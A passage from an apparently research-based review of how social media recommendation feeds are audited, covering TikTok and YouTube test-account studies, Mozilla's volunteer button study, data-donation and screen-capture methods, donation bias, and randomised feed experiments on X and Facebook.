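Even the choice of measure can reverse a result. Twitter's researchers had measured reach, the number of users who saw at least one tweet from a group. Among far-left users in the simulation, ranking reduced the reach of the far-left party LFI by 10% but increased its impressions by 34%. Fewer of these users saw any of the party's tweets on a given day, but those who did saw more of them.

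The simulation is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size. It ranked only tweets from followed accounts and used only likes and retweets to judge interest. It also treated each session as independent, which left out the feedback loop that drives personalisation. Across its whole population, amplification ranged from 12% to 108%, whereas Twitter's researchers had consistently reported more than 100%, and up to 153%.

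### Repeating a TikTok audit three years later

Even an audit with sensible settings describes a platform at only one moment. In January and February 2025, Mosnar and colleagues repeated parts of Boeker and Urman's TikTok audit, more than three and a half years after the original. They also revisited a later study led by Karan Vombatkere, which combined test accounts with data from real users.

The researchers tested how location, watching time, likes and follows changed the feed. In each of 16 scenarios, one account gave a signal, such as liking videos about food or pets, and its partner did not. The two accounts in a 17th pair behaved identically, to measure noise. The researchers planned for every account to scroll through 250 videos in each of four sessions, about a day apart.

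Getting the audit to run took about nine person-months. Boeker and Urman's published code lacked essential parts, including a description of its database, which the team had to reconstruct. The link to the code for Vombatkere's study was broken. The papers left out details such as how long accounts watched videos in some scenarios, and in places they contradicted the code.

TikTok had also changed since the earlier studies. About one item in four was now an advertisement and one in 20 a livestream, far more than before, and the old software could not handle them. The structure of TikTok's web pages differed between countries and changed several times while the team was working. Some of the original accounts had followed a sports event held at the time, so the team had to choose new interests. In Italy, TikTok banned test accounts so quickly that the team couldn't run the audit.

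| Question | Earlier audits | 2025 repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Which action changes the feed most? | Following; watching matters about as much as liking | Watching, then following |
| Does watching for longer matter? | Little beyond 75% of the video | Strongly, but only when an account watched a video for four times its length |
| How much of the feed matches the account's interests? | 30–50% | About 36% |
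| How similar are the feeds of two identical accounts? | 35% | About 10% |

Only the third result clearly held up. The two figures in the last row measure different things, so the fall from 35% to 10% can't show that TikTok's recommendations have become much more diverse, which is how Mosnar and colleagues interpret it. Boeker and Urman counted the posts that two feeds had in common. Mosnar and colleagues compared the hashtags of every video in one feed with those of every video in the other, and averaged the results. Even two identical feeds would score far below 100% on this measure, because a cat video and a football video in them share few hashtags. Videos within a single account's feed were only about 20% similar.

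The apparent decline of following is doubtful too, because TikTok's records lacked follows for most of the accounts. The evidence that watching is important is also weak. Between the first 125 videos and the last 125, the similarity between accounts that watched some videos for longer and their partners fell by only 1.4 to 2.1 percentage points. The average popularity of videos tends to fall as a feed becomes more personal, since niche videos have smaller audiences. But it fell by 2% among accounts that watched randomly chosen videos for longer and by 38% among their partners, which suggests that the partners' feeds became more personal.

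Findings on watching time may differ because of a flaw in earlier set-ups where accounts spent less time on the relevant videos than on the rest. TikTok may also have changed its software, or users may be uploading different videos. Nobody can now separate these explanations, because the earlier auditors did not publish the recommendations their accounts received.

Mosnar and colleagues conclude that audit findings hold only for a short time. They may be right, but their study gives stronger evidence that audits are hard to repeat. When they reran some scenarios with new accounts over a shorter period, they found no significant differences.

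If a regulator orders a platform to change its recommendations, it needs to measure them in the same way before and after to know whether the platform complied. Mosnar and colleagues recommend audits that run continuously, across several platforms, with published code and data.

### One button on YouTube, two answers

Auditors can match test accounts to real users more easily on settings, such as the number of accounts followed, than on behaviour. Two 2022 studies of YouTube show how much behaviour can matter. Both tested whether the buttons for rejecting a recommendation work, but they reached very different conclusions about "Not interested".

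In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) ran test accounts in August 2022. Each account played 40 videos on one topic, watching up to 30 minutes of each. The topics were the alt-right (a white-nationalist movement), opposition to religion, the political left and the political right. The account then tried 40 times to get rid of the topic, using the same method each time. For example, an account assigned to "Not interested" loaded the homepage, clicked the button on the first video from a channel on its topic, and refreshed the page. If it found no such video, it only refreshed. Five accounts tried each method for each topic, and a control group only refreshed the page.

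The researchers recorded the top ten recommendations on the homepage before and after. For the accounts that used "Not interested", recommendations on the unwanted topic fell by an average of 88%, from 57 out of 200 to seven out of 200. The accounts that only refreshed ended with 68 out of 200, so the topic did not fade by itself. However, no method had a significant effect on the list of recommendations beside a video.

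Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, studied real users. Ricks and McCrosky (2022), in *Does This Button Work?*, reported on 22,722 volunteers who had installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos. Mozilla's *Quantitative study* explains that the extension randomly assigned people to six groups. For one group, the button did nothing, like a placebo. For four others, it sent YouTube a signal: "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel", a dislike, or the removal of the video from the user's watch history. The sixth group did not get the button.

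After someone rejected a video, the researchers paired it with each video that YouTube later recommended to that person. They called the recommendation bad if the two videos were too similar. Research assistants judged more than 44,000 pairs, mostly ones that a model had picked to cover a wide range of predicted similarity. Tubefilter, a news site about online video, reports bad-recommendation rates of 39% in the placebo group and 35% in the "Not interested" group. It describes these as percentages of participants, but they are percentages of the judged pairs. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* puts the reduction at 11%.

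The table compares the two studies. The test-account figures show how far the unwanted topic's share of the homepage fell, and Mozilla's show the proportion of bad recommendations that each control prevented.

| Control | Test accounts (Liu and colleagues) | Volunteers (Mozilla) |
|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" | 88% | 11% |
| Remove from watch history | 77% | 29% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 49% | 43% |
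| Dislike | 45% for a video already watched, 30% for a recommended one | 12% |

The studies' results for "Don't recommend channel" are nearly the same. It ranked first in Mozilla's study only because the other controls did so much worse there than with test accounts. A good explanation of the gap between the studies has to account for why it is large for the other controls but small for this one.

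### Which differences could explain the gap

The most striking difference between the test accounts and real users is how often they repeated the same action. An account run by Liu and colleagues could click "Not interested" up to 40 times within a few hours, always on the same topic, after watching only 40 videos. In Mozilla's study, 6,147 people rejected at least one video, and they rejected about five each over up to seven months, on any topic. Most of them presumably also had far longer viewing histories for those few clicks to offset.

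Repetition would also explain why the two studies agree on the channel button. "Not interested" is vague, since a user may dislike the topic, the presenter or just that video. A recommender system can infer little from one click, but 40 clicks on the same topic make it fairly clear that the user dislikes the topic. "Don't recommend channel" is closer to an instruction that the system can carry out at once. Clicking it on a second channel removes that channel too, but isn't needed to clarify the first click. In the test accounts, the button removed nearly all recommendations from the rejected channels, and almost all the remaining recommendations on the topic came from other channels.

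One result in Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* weakens this reading. "Don't recommend channel" still worked better than the other controls when the study counted only recommendations from channels other than the rejected one. It must therefore do more than block a channel. Perhaps YouTube also treats it as a strong sign of dislike.

The two outcome measures also differ. Liu and colleagues' measure covered only the top ten videos on the homepage, immediately after the last click, and counted anything from a channel on the topic. Mozilla counted similar videos on the homepage and in the sidebar, over weeks or months. Liu and colleagues found no significant effect in the sidebar, so including it would probably lower Mozilla's average. This probably explains only part of the gap, because Mozilla found the controls just slightly more effective on the homepage than in the sidebar. The effect did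 not clearly wear off either, as Mozilla found no significant change in how well the controls worked between recommendations made within a week of a rejection, within four weeks and later.

YouTube objected to the idea that its buttons should remove similar videos. A spokesperson quoted in Android Central's *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds* said that users can block a video or a channel, but the controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints". This is a fair point against counting every similar video as a failure, and Mozilla admits that one click need not suppress a whole topic for good. But YouTube's statement doesn't fit the other study, where repeatedly clicking "Not interested" removed most of a topic from the homepage.

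Later viewing is another possible cause. The test accounts watched nothing while they were clicking "Not interested", whereas Mozilla's volunteers kept using YouTube, and someone who rejects one horror video may well watch another the next day. Mozilla assigned people to groups at random, so this should have happened about equally often in every group and would not bias the comparison. It could still have outweighed the effect of the button, since YouTube would have received one sign of dislike and many signs of interest.

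The volunteers could use YouTube's own buttons alongside Mozilla's. After Mozilla left out the heaviest users, people in the group without the extra button gave YouTube feedback about 23 times per 1,000 videos watched. If the placebo group did the same, it was not a pure comparison group, and Mozilla's estimates are somewhat too low.

Neither study isolated the effect of the number of clicks or of what people watched afterwards, so they don't show how much each difference contributed. Repetition is the most likely main cause because it best fits the pattern across the buttons.

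Ordinary users' opinions of YouTube's "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel" buttons match Mozilla's ranking of the two, not the ranking from the test accounts. Liu and colleagues surveyed 300 adult YouTube users in the United States and weighted the answers to match the age and gender of YouTube's adult users there. Users of "Not interested" rated its effectiveness at 3.4 out of 5, while users of "Don't recommend channel" rated that button at 4.1. About 44% of those surveyed did not know that "Not interested" existed. Among those who knew of it and had received unwanted recommendations, 83% had used it.

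Few people seem to press "Not interested" as persistently as the test accounts did. In *Don't Mess Up My Algorithm* (2026), an interview study of people who exchange memes with friends, 18 participants said they used the button only on particular posts or scrolled past instead. They could not tell whether it had any effect, so they had little reason to keep pressing it.

### The same question on TikTok

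YouTube may well have changed its recommendations since 2022, so neither figure is a guide to how the button works now. A test published by Kaplan and colleagues in 2026 also shows what happens when an account starts watching again. They used TikTok's mobile app, whereas most earlier auditors had used the website.

Researchers developed a way to copy a TikTok account's history to a new account. When someone watches a video, the app sends TikTok a report. The researchers recorded these reports from one account, altered them to appear to come from a new account, and sent them again. TikTok then treated the new account as if it had watched the same videos. In a check, the feeds of four cloned accounts contained about as many cooking videos as the original account's feed, and many more than the feeds of accounts with no history. Auditors can therefore give several accounts the same history and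 then make them behave differently.

In the first experiment, accounts built up an interest in cooking, and their clones then scrolled through 200 videos each. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for clones that kept watching it. It made up 16% for clones that skipped cooking videos and 4.75% for clones that marked every one "Not interested", which is 47.5% and 84.4% less than for the clones that kept watching. The 4.75% share was statistically indistinguishable from that of an account with no interest in cooking. The clones that used the "Not interested" button watched each cooking video first, so pressing the button had more effect than watching.

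The team then ran 15 experiments, five each on cooking, fitness and sports betting. In ten of them, clicking "Not interested" reduced content on the topic significantly more than skipping did. In the other five, the two worked about equally well.

Some of the accounts then stopped rejecting the topic and began watching it again, while matching accounts kept rejecting it. Kaplan and colleagues counted a relapse if the account that resumed watching received significantly more videos on the topic than its match.

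| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

In a third of the experiments, renewed viewing could override even a long series of clicks on "Not interested". This makes it more plausible that later viewing partly explains Mozilla's weak results, although Mozilla studied YouTube and these experiments used TikTok. The individual counts are rough because each relapse test compared one account with one other and treated their videos as independent, as Solarova and colleagues did in their audit of advertising. An unusual account could therefore produce a relapse or hide one.

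We learn less about repetition from the TikTok test. Over 200 consecutive videos, its accounts rejected every one that the software recognised as being on the topic, and their 84% is close to the 88% on YouTube. The two results suggest that persistent clicking can work on both platforms, but they don't show what happens when someone gives up after five clicks.

### Control as the purpose of the method

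Auditors do not dispute most of this. Liu and colleagues grant that Mozilla's experiment reflects everyday use in a way that test accounts cannot. They defend their own design by arguing that Mozilla could not isolate what one button does to one topic, because its volunteers could reject videos on any topic, watch similar videos later and press other buttons. Kaplan and colleagues say they wanted to isolate the effect of a negative signal, not to imitate people, and they describe this precision as both the strength of the method and its core weakness.

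The defence is sound when the question is whether a feature works if people use it consistently. Medical researchers similarly distinguish between how well a drug works when patients take every dose and how well it works in ordinary practice. If a drug fails in practice, it may be useless or patients may not be taking it, and only a controlled trial can show which is true. Likewise, Mozilla's result alone could have meant that YouTube ignored "Not interested". The test accounts rule that out for 2022, at least on the homepage.

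But the defence doesn't support a claim about how much the button helps the public. Liu and colleagues come close to making one when they advise users who want to remove a topic to use "Not interested". The advice is reasonable for someone prepared to click dozens of times and stop watching the topic. Mozilla's figures suggest that "Don't recommend channel" works better for people who will click only once or twice.

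Kaplan and colleagues are more careful, writing that their findings do not undermine the experience of users who saw no change, since an effect can be statistically significant and still fall short of what people expect. Their cloning method could also help to relate test results to real users' experience. Researchers could give identical copies of an account one, five or 40 clicks, have some resume watching the topic, and compare the feeds. They would first need records of real users' behaviour to choose realistic numbers of clicks.

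## How do researchers record what real users are shown?

Researchers record real users' behaviour mainly with four tools: browser extensions, donated export files, screen capture on phones, and tracking panels, in which a company logs the web visits of a recruited sample of people over time. With all four, users keep control of their own accounts. The tools differ in how much they capture of exposure, consumption and context (the circumstances of use, such as why someone opened an app).

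| Instrument | Exposure | Consumption | Context | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser extension | Posts on the page, in order | Likes, shares and clicks in the browser | Little | Phone apps |
| Export file | Rarely, except where videos play automatically | Videos watched, searches and likes, often going back months | Dates and times | Items offered but not opened |
| Screen capture | Whatever is on the screen | Partly, from how long an item stays there | What the person did before and after, if all apps are included | Anything between captures; usually iPhones |
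| Tracking panel | Almost none | Pages visited, across many sites | The route from site to site | The content of personalised pages |

### Browser extensions

A volunteer installs a browser extension on a computer and consents to the collection. Whenever the volunteer opens the platform, the extension copies the posts on the page, records any reactions to them and sends both to the researchers. The French extension Horus did this for Twitter, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used its data on reading habits in their simulation.

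*Auditing the audits* reports that Horus was installed 2,258 times between October 2022 and January 2024, but only 739 users were active on Twitter. They received more than 16.7 million tweet impressions, liked 91,129 tweets and retweeted 20,724. That is about one like for every 183 impressions, so a researcher who could see only likes would miss more than 99% of what the platform showed these users.

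The low rate also makes reactions to any particular subject hard to study. If one impression in 100 concerned vaccines, and people liked those tweets at the usual rate, the Horus archive would contain about 900 likes of vaccine tweets, little more than one per volunteer. A smaller study, with 100 volunteers who each see 2,000 tweets, would record about 11 such likes. Chance could easily make that 6 or 16, so researchers could not tell whether people like angry vaccine tweets more than calm ones. But they would still have 2,000 impressions of vaccine tweets, enough for a reasonable estimate of exposure.

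Accuracy is a poor measure of software that predicts likes, because a model that predicted "no like" for every tweet would be right more than 99% of the time without finding a single liked tweet. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti instead scored their models by average precision, which depends on how well a model ranks the liked tweets above the rest. The scores were 86.3% for likes and 77.6% for retweets, which are rarer.

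Rare content is also often concentrated among a few people. *Data Donation*, a page by the American research organisation NORC, reports that 10% of users in one analysis saw about half of the gambling content. In a sample of 100, about half the evidence would then come from ten people, and replacing two or three of them could change the result.

### Donated export files

Many platforms let users download an archive of their activity, which data-protection law requires in Europe. The Australian Internet Observatory's *2026 Mid-Point Co-Design Overview* describes the usual process, in which participants follow instructions to request and download the archive, upload it to a donation tool, review it and choose what to send. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (Zhao, Magu and colleagues, 2026) describes tools such as Port, which processes the archive on the participant's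 device so that researchers receive only the parts they need.

Donated data can contain little detail about what users were shown. *The Challenges of Working with TikTok Data Donations* (Bruns, 2026) reports on a talk by Felicia Loecherbach on donations from about 100 Dutch adolescents. The files recorded 23 million activities over an average of 3.6 years per person, but TikTok supplied only links and times. To find out what the videos were about, the researchers had to retrieve them, about nine terabytes in all, and could do so only for those still publicly available.

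Researchers also have to work out how long someone watched each video. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) describes inferring this from the history file and comparing it with the video's length. If one video starts at 21:04:10 and the next at 21:04:22, the user spent at most 12 seconds on the first. The last video before the user closes the app has no such end point.

TikTok plays one video after another, so a list of videos played should come close to a list of videos shown. YouTube's homepage offers a choice of videos, but an exported watch history contains only those the user opened. Researchers therefore can't tell from the export whether a user who watched no election videos ignored dozens of them or was shown none.

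Platforms also decide how far back the files go. *Longitudinal Data Donation Behavior and Data Omission across Four Social Media Platforms*, a study of German internet users, found that TikTok typically provided three months of watch history and Instagram only seven days, while YouTube let users set the period. Researchers comparing all three could therefore cover only seven days, unless they asked for new files repeatedly.

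### Screen capture on phones

Screen capture can record apps that a desktop extension misses. For *Daily Affect Fluctuations in Phone Screen Content Predict Anxiety and Depressive Symptoms*, Kelly, Chi and colleagues (2026) collected a screenshot every five seconds of phone use from 145 adults for up to a year. The median participant contributed about 750,000 images, or more than 1,000 hours of phone use. The full set came to 111 million images, so the researchers needed software to rate their emotional tone.

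Other tools keep much less. According to its privacy policy (ADM+S, *The Mobile Observation Ad Toolkit*), one Australian research app records an Android phone's screen but checks which app is open and discards anything outside Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. It then uses image analysis to pick out the advertisements and puts them in an album, where participants can delete any they do not want to share. *Charting the Rise of Third-Party Social Media Advertising* (Bruns, 2025) reports that more than 100 people used the tool during the 2025 Australian election. Political advertisements made up 5% of the advertisements captured on Facebook, 2% on Instagram and virtually none on TikTok.

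Most such studies exclude iPhone users. *Beyond Screen Time* (2026) notes that Apple's system does not let outside apps passively collect data on app use, so one study of adolescents required an Android phone. In *An Open-Source Smartphone Screen-Recording Tool with Application to Political Science Research*, Muise, Cornelius and colleagues (2026) attribute the limited use of screen recording to technical, operational, analytical and ethical barriers, and offer free software to lower them.

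*ScreenTK* (2024) points out that screenshots taken at intervals also miss things. With a five-second interval, a video that stays on the screen for one second has a one-in-five chance of being captured. If someone flicks past 90 videos after a second each and watches ten for half a minute each, the screenshots will include all ten watched videos but only about 18 of the skipped ones. If nine of the skipped videos and five of the watched ones were political, politics made up 14% of the videos the person was shown, but about 24% of those in the screenshots. The screenshots therefore partly measure what people watch rather than what they are shown, especially in feeds they scroll quickly.

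A large archive can still hold little on a given subject. In *Identification, Impacts, and Opportunities of Three Common Measurement Considerations* (2023), which used screenshots from 115 Americans, 1.99% of 125,473 labelled images, or about 2,500, contained political content.

The research app used in *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2024) asked participants why they were using their phones, which images alone don't show. In selected sessions, when a participant had stayed in an app for more than five seconds, the research app displayed the question "why are you here" with seven possible answers, then began taking screenshots. The answers supply context that the other instruments lack, but having to explain why they opened TikTok may well make people close it sooner.

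### Tracking panels

*Exposed* (2025) reproduces the instructions that the polling company YouGov gives to members of its Pulse panel. Members add a tracker to their browser, accept the terms and earn points only while it runs. They can delete it whenever they like.

A panel's log records which sites a person visited and in what order, so researchers can tell whether the person reached a news article from a search engine or a social network. But the log records only the addresses of pages, not their content. If a panel member opens a YouTube video, the log contains the video's address but not the recommendations beside it. Researchers who visit the address later will see recommendations chosen for them rather than for the panel member. The problem is worse for a social media feed, where everyone's log may contain the same address even though everyone sees a different page.

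### Preference, exposure and consumption in one news app

None of these instruments reliably records both everything a system offered and everything the user did in response. Platforms' own logs come closer. Park used the logs of a mobile news app for the first half of 2026, which contained 1,583 user profiles, 95,143 recommended items and 17,512 clicks. The study measured the gap between recommendations and clicks, how closely people's stated interests matched the range of their reading, and how they reached the articles.

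Park compared users' interests with their reading by calculating the Jaccard index between the news categories each user had selected and the three they clicked most. A user who chose politics, sport and technology but mostly read politics, crime and business would have one category in common out of five, an index of 0.2, which was also the median. The mean was 0.23, against 0.16 when Park shuffled the interests among users, so the selected categories captured little of the range of what people read.

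The share of clicks that went to recommended articles also varied with where users clicked. Headline sections accounted for 65.4% of clicks, and pages for a single news category accounted for 14.0%. On the category pages, 17.9% of clicks went to an article on the day's recommendation list, compared with 10.1% in the headline sections.

When Park compared equal numbers of clicks and recommendations, a user's largest category made up about seven percentage points more of their clicks than of their recommendations. The gap in concentration was 0.082 on a standard index that sums the squares of the categories' shares. Someone who reads four categories equally scores 0.25 on this index, and someone who reads only one scores 1.

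These results come from a small and unusually active part of the user base. Only 698 of the 1,583 users had both a profile and a usable click, and only 251 had enough data for the concentration comparison. The users whose reading seemed to match their interests least had a median of two clicks, while those with the closest match had eight. A user with two clicks has little chance to show a range of interests, so some of the mismatch must come from the lack of data.

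Even these logs were incomplete. A third of the usable clicks came on days with no recommendation list for that user. For the rest, Park could not tell whether the app had recommended an article before or after the user clicked on it that day. The app also stored only each user's latest list of interests. Someone who began reading about football in February and added sport to their profile in May would appear to have been reading in line with their stated interests all along.

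### Who agrees to be recorded

Researchers outside a platform depend on people to consent and then complete the task, which most don't do. In the German study of four platforms, researchers invited 2,318 people to donate data in 2024, offering five euros for the first file and three for each further one. Only 297 (12.8%) donated anything. The donation rate was 8.2% among Instagram users, 7.7% among YouTube users, 6.8% among Facebook users and 5.8% among TikTok users.

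Many people drop out after agreeing to donate their data. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) reports that 430 of 1,590 invited survey participants signed up to donate their TikTok data, but 203 of them never came back, which leaves at most 14% of those invited. The rate was higher in a Facebook study by Keusch (2024), *Do you have two minutes to talk about your data?*. About 80% of more than 900 German users said they were willing to donate, and about a third of those succeeded, or roughly 27% of the total.

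A low rate does not by itself make the results wrong. The error in an average is

$$\text{bias} = (1-r)(\bar{y}_D - \bar{y}_N)$$

where $r$ is the proportion of people who donate, $\bar{y}_D$ is the average among donors and $\bar{y}_N$ is the average among everyone else. If 13% donate, and politics makes up 10% of donors' feeds but 6% of other people's, the bias is $0.87 \times 4$, or about 3.5 percentage points. The researchers would report 10% when the true figure was 6.5%. If donors' feeds were like everyone else's, the bias would be zero at any rate of donation. The trouble is that $\bar{y}_N$ is exactly what the researchers don't have.

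Recruiting a balanced sample does not guarantee a balanced set of donors. The German study set quotas for age, gender and education, with extra young adults, but obtained data from only about one person in eight. Researchers can give more weight to donors from under-represented groups, but this corrects the bias only if donors and non-donors within each group have similar feeds. A 50-year-old who is comfortable uploading an archive may use YouTube quite differently from one who isn't.

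People's stated willingness to donate their data is a poor predictor of whether they will. Kmetty and Stefkovics (2025), in *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment*, surveyed people in 2022 and invited the same people to make a real donation nine months later. The correlation between stated willingness and donation was 0.28. Willingness was associated mainly with attitudes, whereas actual donation depended more on demographic characteristics, so a correction based on the survey answers would have adjusted for the wrong factors.

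A more promising remedy is to make the task quicker. In a randomised experiment with Facebook and Instagram users, *How Much Data Should I Request?* (2026) compared requests for the default year of data with requests for the full account history. People asked for the full history were less likely to finish. The paper attributes this mainly to platforms taking longer to deliver large files, rather than to privacy concerns. However, a measure of someone's settled habits may capture only their recent ones if it relies on the shorter file.

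Repeating the request had a less certain benefit. When the German researchers asked again about six months later, 14.0% of participants donated, up from 12.8%. The researchers suggest that people may have come to trust or understand the process. But the increase is small enough that it could be due to chance, and only half of the original participants took part the second time, so those who stayed may have been the more willing ones. Of the first donors, 68% did not donate again.

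### Changed behaviour and missing records

People who know an app is photographing their screen may avoid certain videos or watch them on another device. Extensions, screen capture and tracking panels all carry this risk, and none of the studies described above measured it. Donated exports have an advantage because the platform recorded the behaviour before the researchers asked for it, though this advantage weakens when participants know a second request is coming. Researchers could estimate the effect of recording by asking for an export that covers the weeks before and after someone installs a recorder, and comparing the two periods.

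Participants can also delete some of their data afterwards. In the first round of the German study, 40 of the 297 donors did. They tended to delete comments, searches and lists of accounts, and those who deleted from a category often removed most of it. Nobody deleted any TikTok watch history. This helps studies of exposure, but it may not mean that donors were comfortable sharing their history. They saw only links and times, so they could hardly tell which videos they might have wanted to hide.

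Platforms lose far more data than participants delete. In *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), 466 Americans submitted TikTok files, and only 119 of the files contained a watch history. Possible reasons include little recent activity, privacy settings and faults in the export. Facebook changed the structure of its files during the German study, and the researchers' software failed to read an unknown number of them. Loecherbach's team found that repeated requests to TikTok produced different data.

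Researchers can mistake a missing record for missing behaviour. The German researchers accepted only files that contained a watch history, which guards against counting a broken export as a person who watched nothing, but also excludes anyone who really did watch nothing. Test accounts offer a better check because their owners know exactly what they did. Mosnar and colleagues used them to spot the likes and follows missing from TikTok's records.

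In *User-centric approaches for collecting Facebook data in the post-API age*, Breuer, Kmetty and colleagues (2022) compared a browser plug-in with donated archives, in two separate studies, and found that each had limitations. Using both methods with the same people would show how much each one misses, but it would ask more of volunteers, who already tend to drop out. Better data exports from platforms would also help. In *Fulfilling data access obligations*, Hase, Ausloos and colleagues (2024) ask how platforms could and should support donation studies.

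### A record of two sets of choices

Even with a complete record from a perfectly representative sample, researchers would still face the hardest problem, which is working out why the platform showed people those posts. Suppose angry political posts make up 30% of a volunteer's feed. The platform may push such posts to everyone, or it may have learned that this volunteer opens them. Either explanation could produce the same record.

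Kelly and colleagues found that people tended to report more depressive symptoms after their screen content had been more negative than usual for them. Their feeds may have become more negative and lowered their mood, or they may have looked for negative content because their mood was already falling.

Recording a chronological feed at the same time as the ranked one helps researchers narrow down why the ranked feed shows what it does. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) used data from 806 Americans whose ranked and chronological Twitter feeds another team had collected simultaneously in February 2023. Because both feeds belonged to the same person, differences in whom people followed could not explain the gap between them. About 77% of the participants leaned left, so for their main analysis the researchers matched each of the 188 right-leaning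 participants with a similar left-leaning one and excluded the rest. The results were largely the same in the full sample.

Right-leaning accounts gained more visibility from ranking than left-leaning ones, whether the feed belonged to a Democrat, a Republican or an independent. Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of the 376 matched participants and the ranked feeds of 179. The right-leaning accounts' advantage disappeared once the researchers adjusted for verification, posting style and attention from Musk. They conclude that the advantage probably came from agitating posts and Musk's attention rather than political leaning itself. But if Musk preferred to reply to right-leaning accounts, adjusting for those replies removes part of the tilt that worried Twitter's critics.

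Efstratiou and colleagues call their work a description of what users experienced, not a strict causal test of what the algorithm did beyond users' preferences. The ranking already reflected what those 806 people had liked and opened before February 2023, and the recordings can't show what it would have served them if they had behaved differently.

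## How can an experiment with real users show what a feed does to them?

Researchers can test whether a feed affects people's moods by changing the feed for randomly chosen users. A recording alone can't establish this, because a person's mood may also affect what appears in their feed.

### Why a lottery works

In 2023, X let its users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that American users who had chosen the chronological feed were on average older, better educated and more likely to use X for serious news. If the two groups also differ in their politics, the feeds may have caused the difference, or it may have existed before the users chose a feed.

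Let $Y_1$ be a person's opinion after some weeks on the ranked feed, and $Y_0$ the same person's opinion after the same weeks on the chronological one. Nobody can live through both. If $R$ stands for people who chose the ranked feed and $C$ for people who chose the chronological one, comparing the two groups gives

$$E[Y_1 \mid R]-E[Y_0 \mid C]=\underbrace{E[Y_1-Y_0 \mid R]}_{\text{effect of the feed}}+\underbrace{E[Y_0 \mid R]-E[Y_0 \mid C]}_{\text{difference between the people}}$$

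Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of people who prefer the ranked feed oppose some policy, compared with 20% of those who prefer the chronological feed, and that neither feed changes anyone's opinion. If people choose their own feeds, comparing the two groups shows a 10-point gap that the feeds didn't cause. If researchers instead assign each person a feed at random, both groups contain about the same mix of people, and only chance differences remain.

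Randomly assigning users to different feeds balances the groups on traits that nobody has measured, such as stubbornness, as well as those in a questionnaire. Participants' tastes can still change during the experiment, and they go on liking, skipping and following, so the experiment measures the combined effect of the feed and everything people do in response to it.

A platform can randomly assign users to different feeds in its own software, which reaches huge numbers of people on every device but requires the company's cooperation. Researchers can also pay people to switch a setting that the platform already offers, which doesn't require the company's help but limits the comparison to existing settings. Or volunteers can install a browser extension that alters the page before they see it, as Mozilla's did when it added a button to YouTube. An extension can test rankings that no platform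 offers, though usually only on a desktop computer.

### Meta's experiments in 2020

During the 2020 US election, academics ran several experiments with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. One, led by Andrew Guess of Princeton University, replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones from late September to late December. According to a summary by Gauthier and colleagues, the change substantially altered the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

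Another experiment removed reshared posts from the feeds of a random subset of 23,000 Facebook users for three months. These users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked less, according to a news item from Princeton's public-affairs school (Princeton SPIA, 2023). Their political attitudes did not measurably change either.

The later dispute is about how Facebook ranked the feed during those months. From around the start of November 2020, Meta made 63 emergency changes to the ranking to make untrustworthy election news less visible, according to India Education Diary's *UMass Amherst-Led Team Challenges Claims About Facebook’s Algorithm and Election Misinformation*. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that these changes reduced misinformation in the study's control group, which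 used the ranked feed. They argue that readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's ordinary ranking protects people from misinformation better than a chronological feed does.

Their objection applies more directly to the finding on what people saw than to the finding on attitudes. If the emergency changes stayed in force until the study ended, the researchers spent more than half of its 13 weeks comparing a chronological feed with an unusually cautious ranked one. Facebook's ordinary ranking might have changed opinions even though the cautious version did not. The critique doesn't show this, but the experiment can't rule it out.

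Even without the emergency changes, the experiment would have tested only what happens when people stop using a ranked feed. Most participants had presumably used one for years, so any effect on their opinions could already have occurred.

### Switching X's ranked feed on and off

Gauthier and colleagues tested switching feeds in both directions, without X's involvement. The polling company YouGov approached 13,265 members of its American panel, and 6,043 people who used X at least several times a month completed an opening survey in July 2023. About 76% were using the ranked feed, X's default, and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and offered $2.50 for staying on it and returning for a second survey. After an average of seven weeks, 4,965 people did.

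This design amounts to two experiments, one with the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed and one with the 3,759 who started on the ranked feed. In each, some people switched to the other feed and the rest stayed. The table gives the differences, in percentage points, between those the researchers told to switch and those they told to stay.

| Outcome | Switching the ranked feed on | Switching it off |
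|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritised issues important to Republicans, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching the ranked feed on were statistically significant at the 5% level, and none of the effects of switching it off were. Of those told to switch to the ranked feed, 25.2% considered the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those told to stay on the chronological one. The 95% interval for that difference is wide, from 0.8 to 10.2 points. An index combining all the questions on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (0.04 to 0.21).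 A shift of that size would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile.

The comparisons group people by the feed the researchers assigned, whether or not they used it. Excluding those who didn't would undermine the randomisation, since people who abandon a feed may be the ones who dislike its politics. About 85% reported using the assigned feed always or most of the time. If the other 15% used the opposite feed, the groups differed in their use of the ranked feed by 70 points rather than 100, and the effect among people who did as asked could be nearer $5.5/0.7$, or about 8 points.

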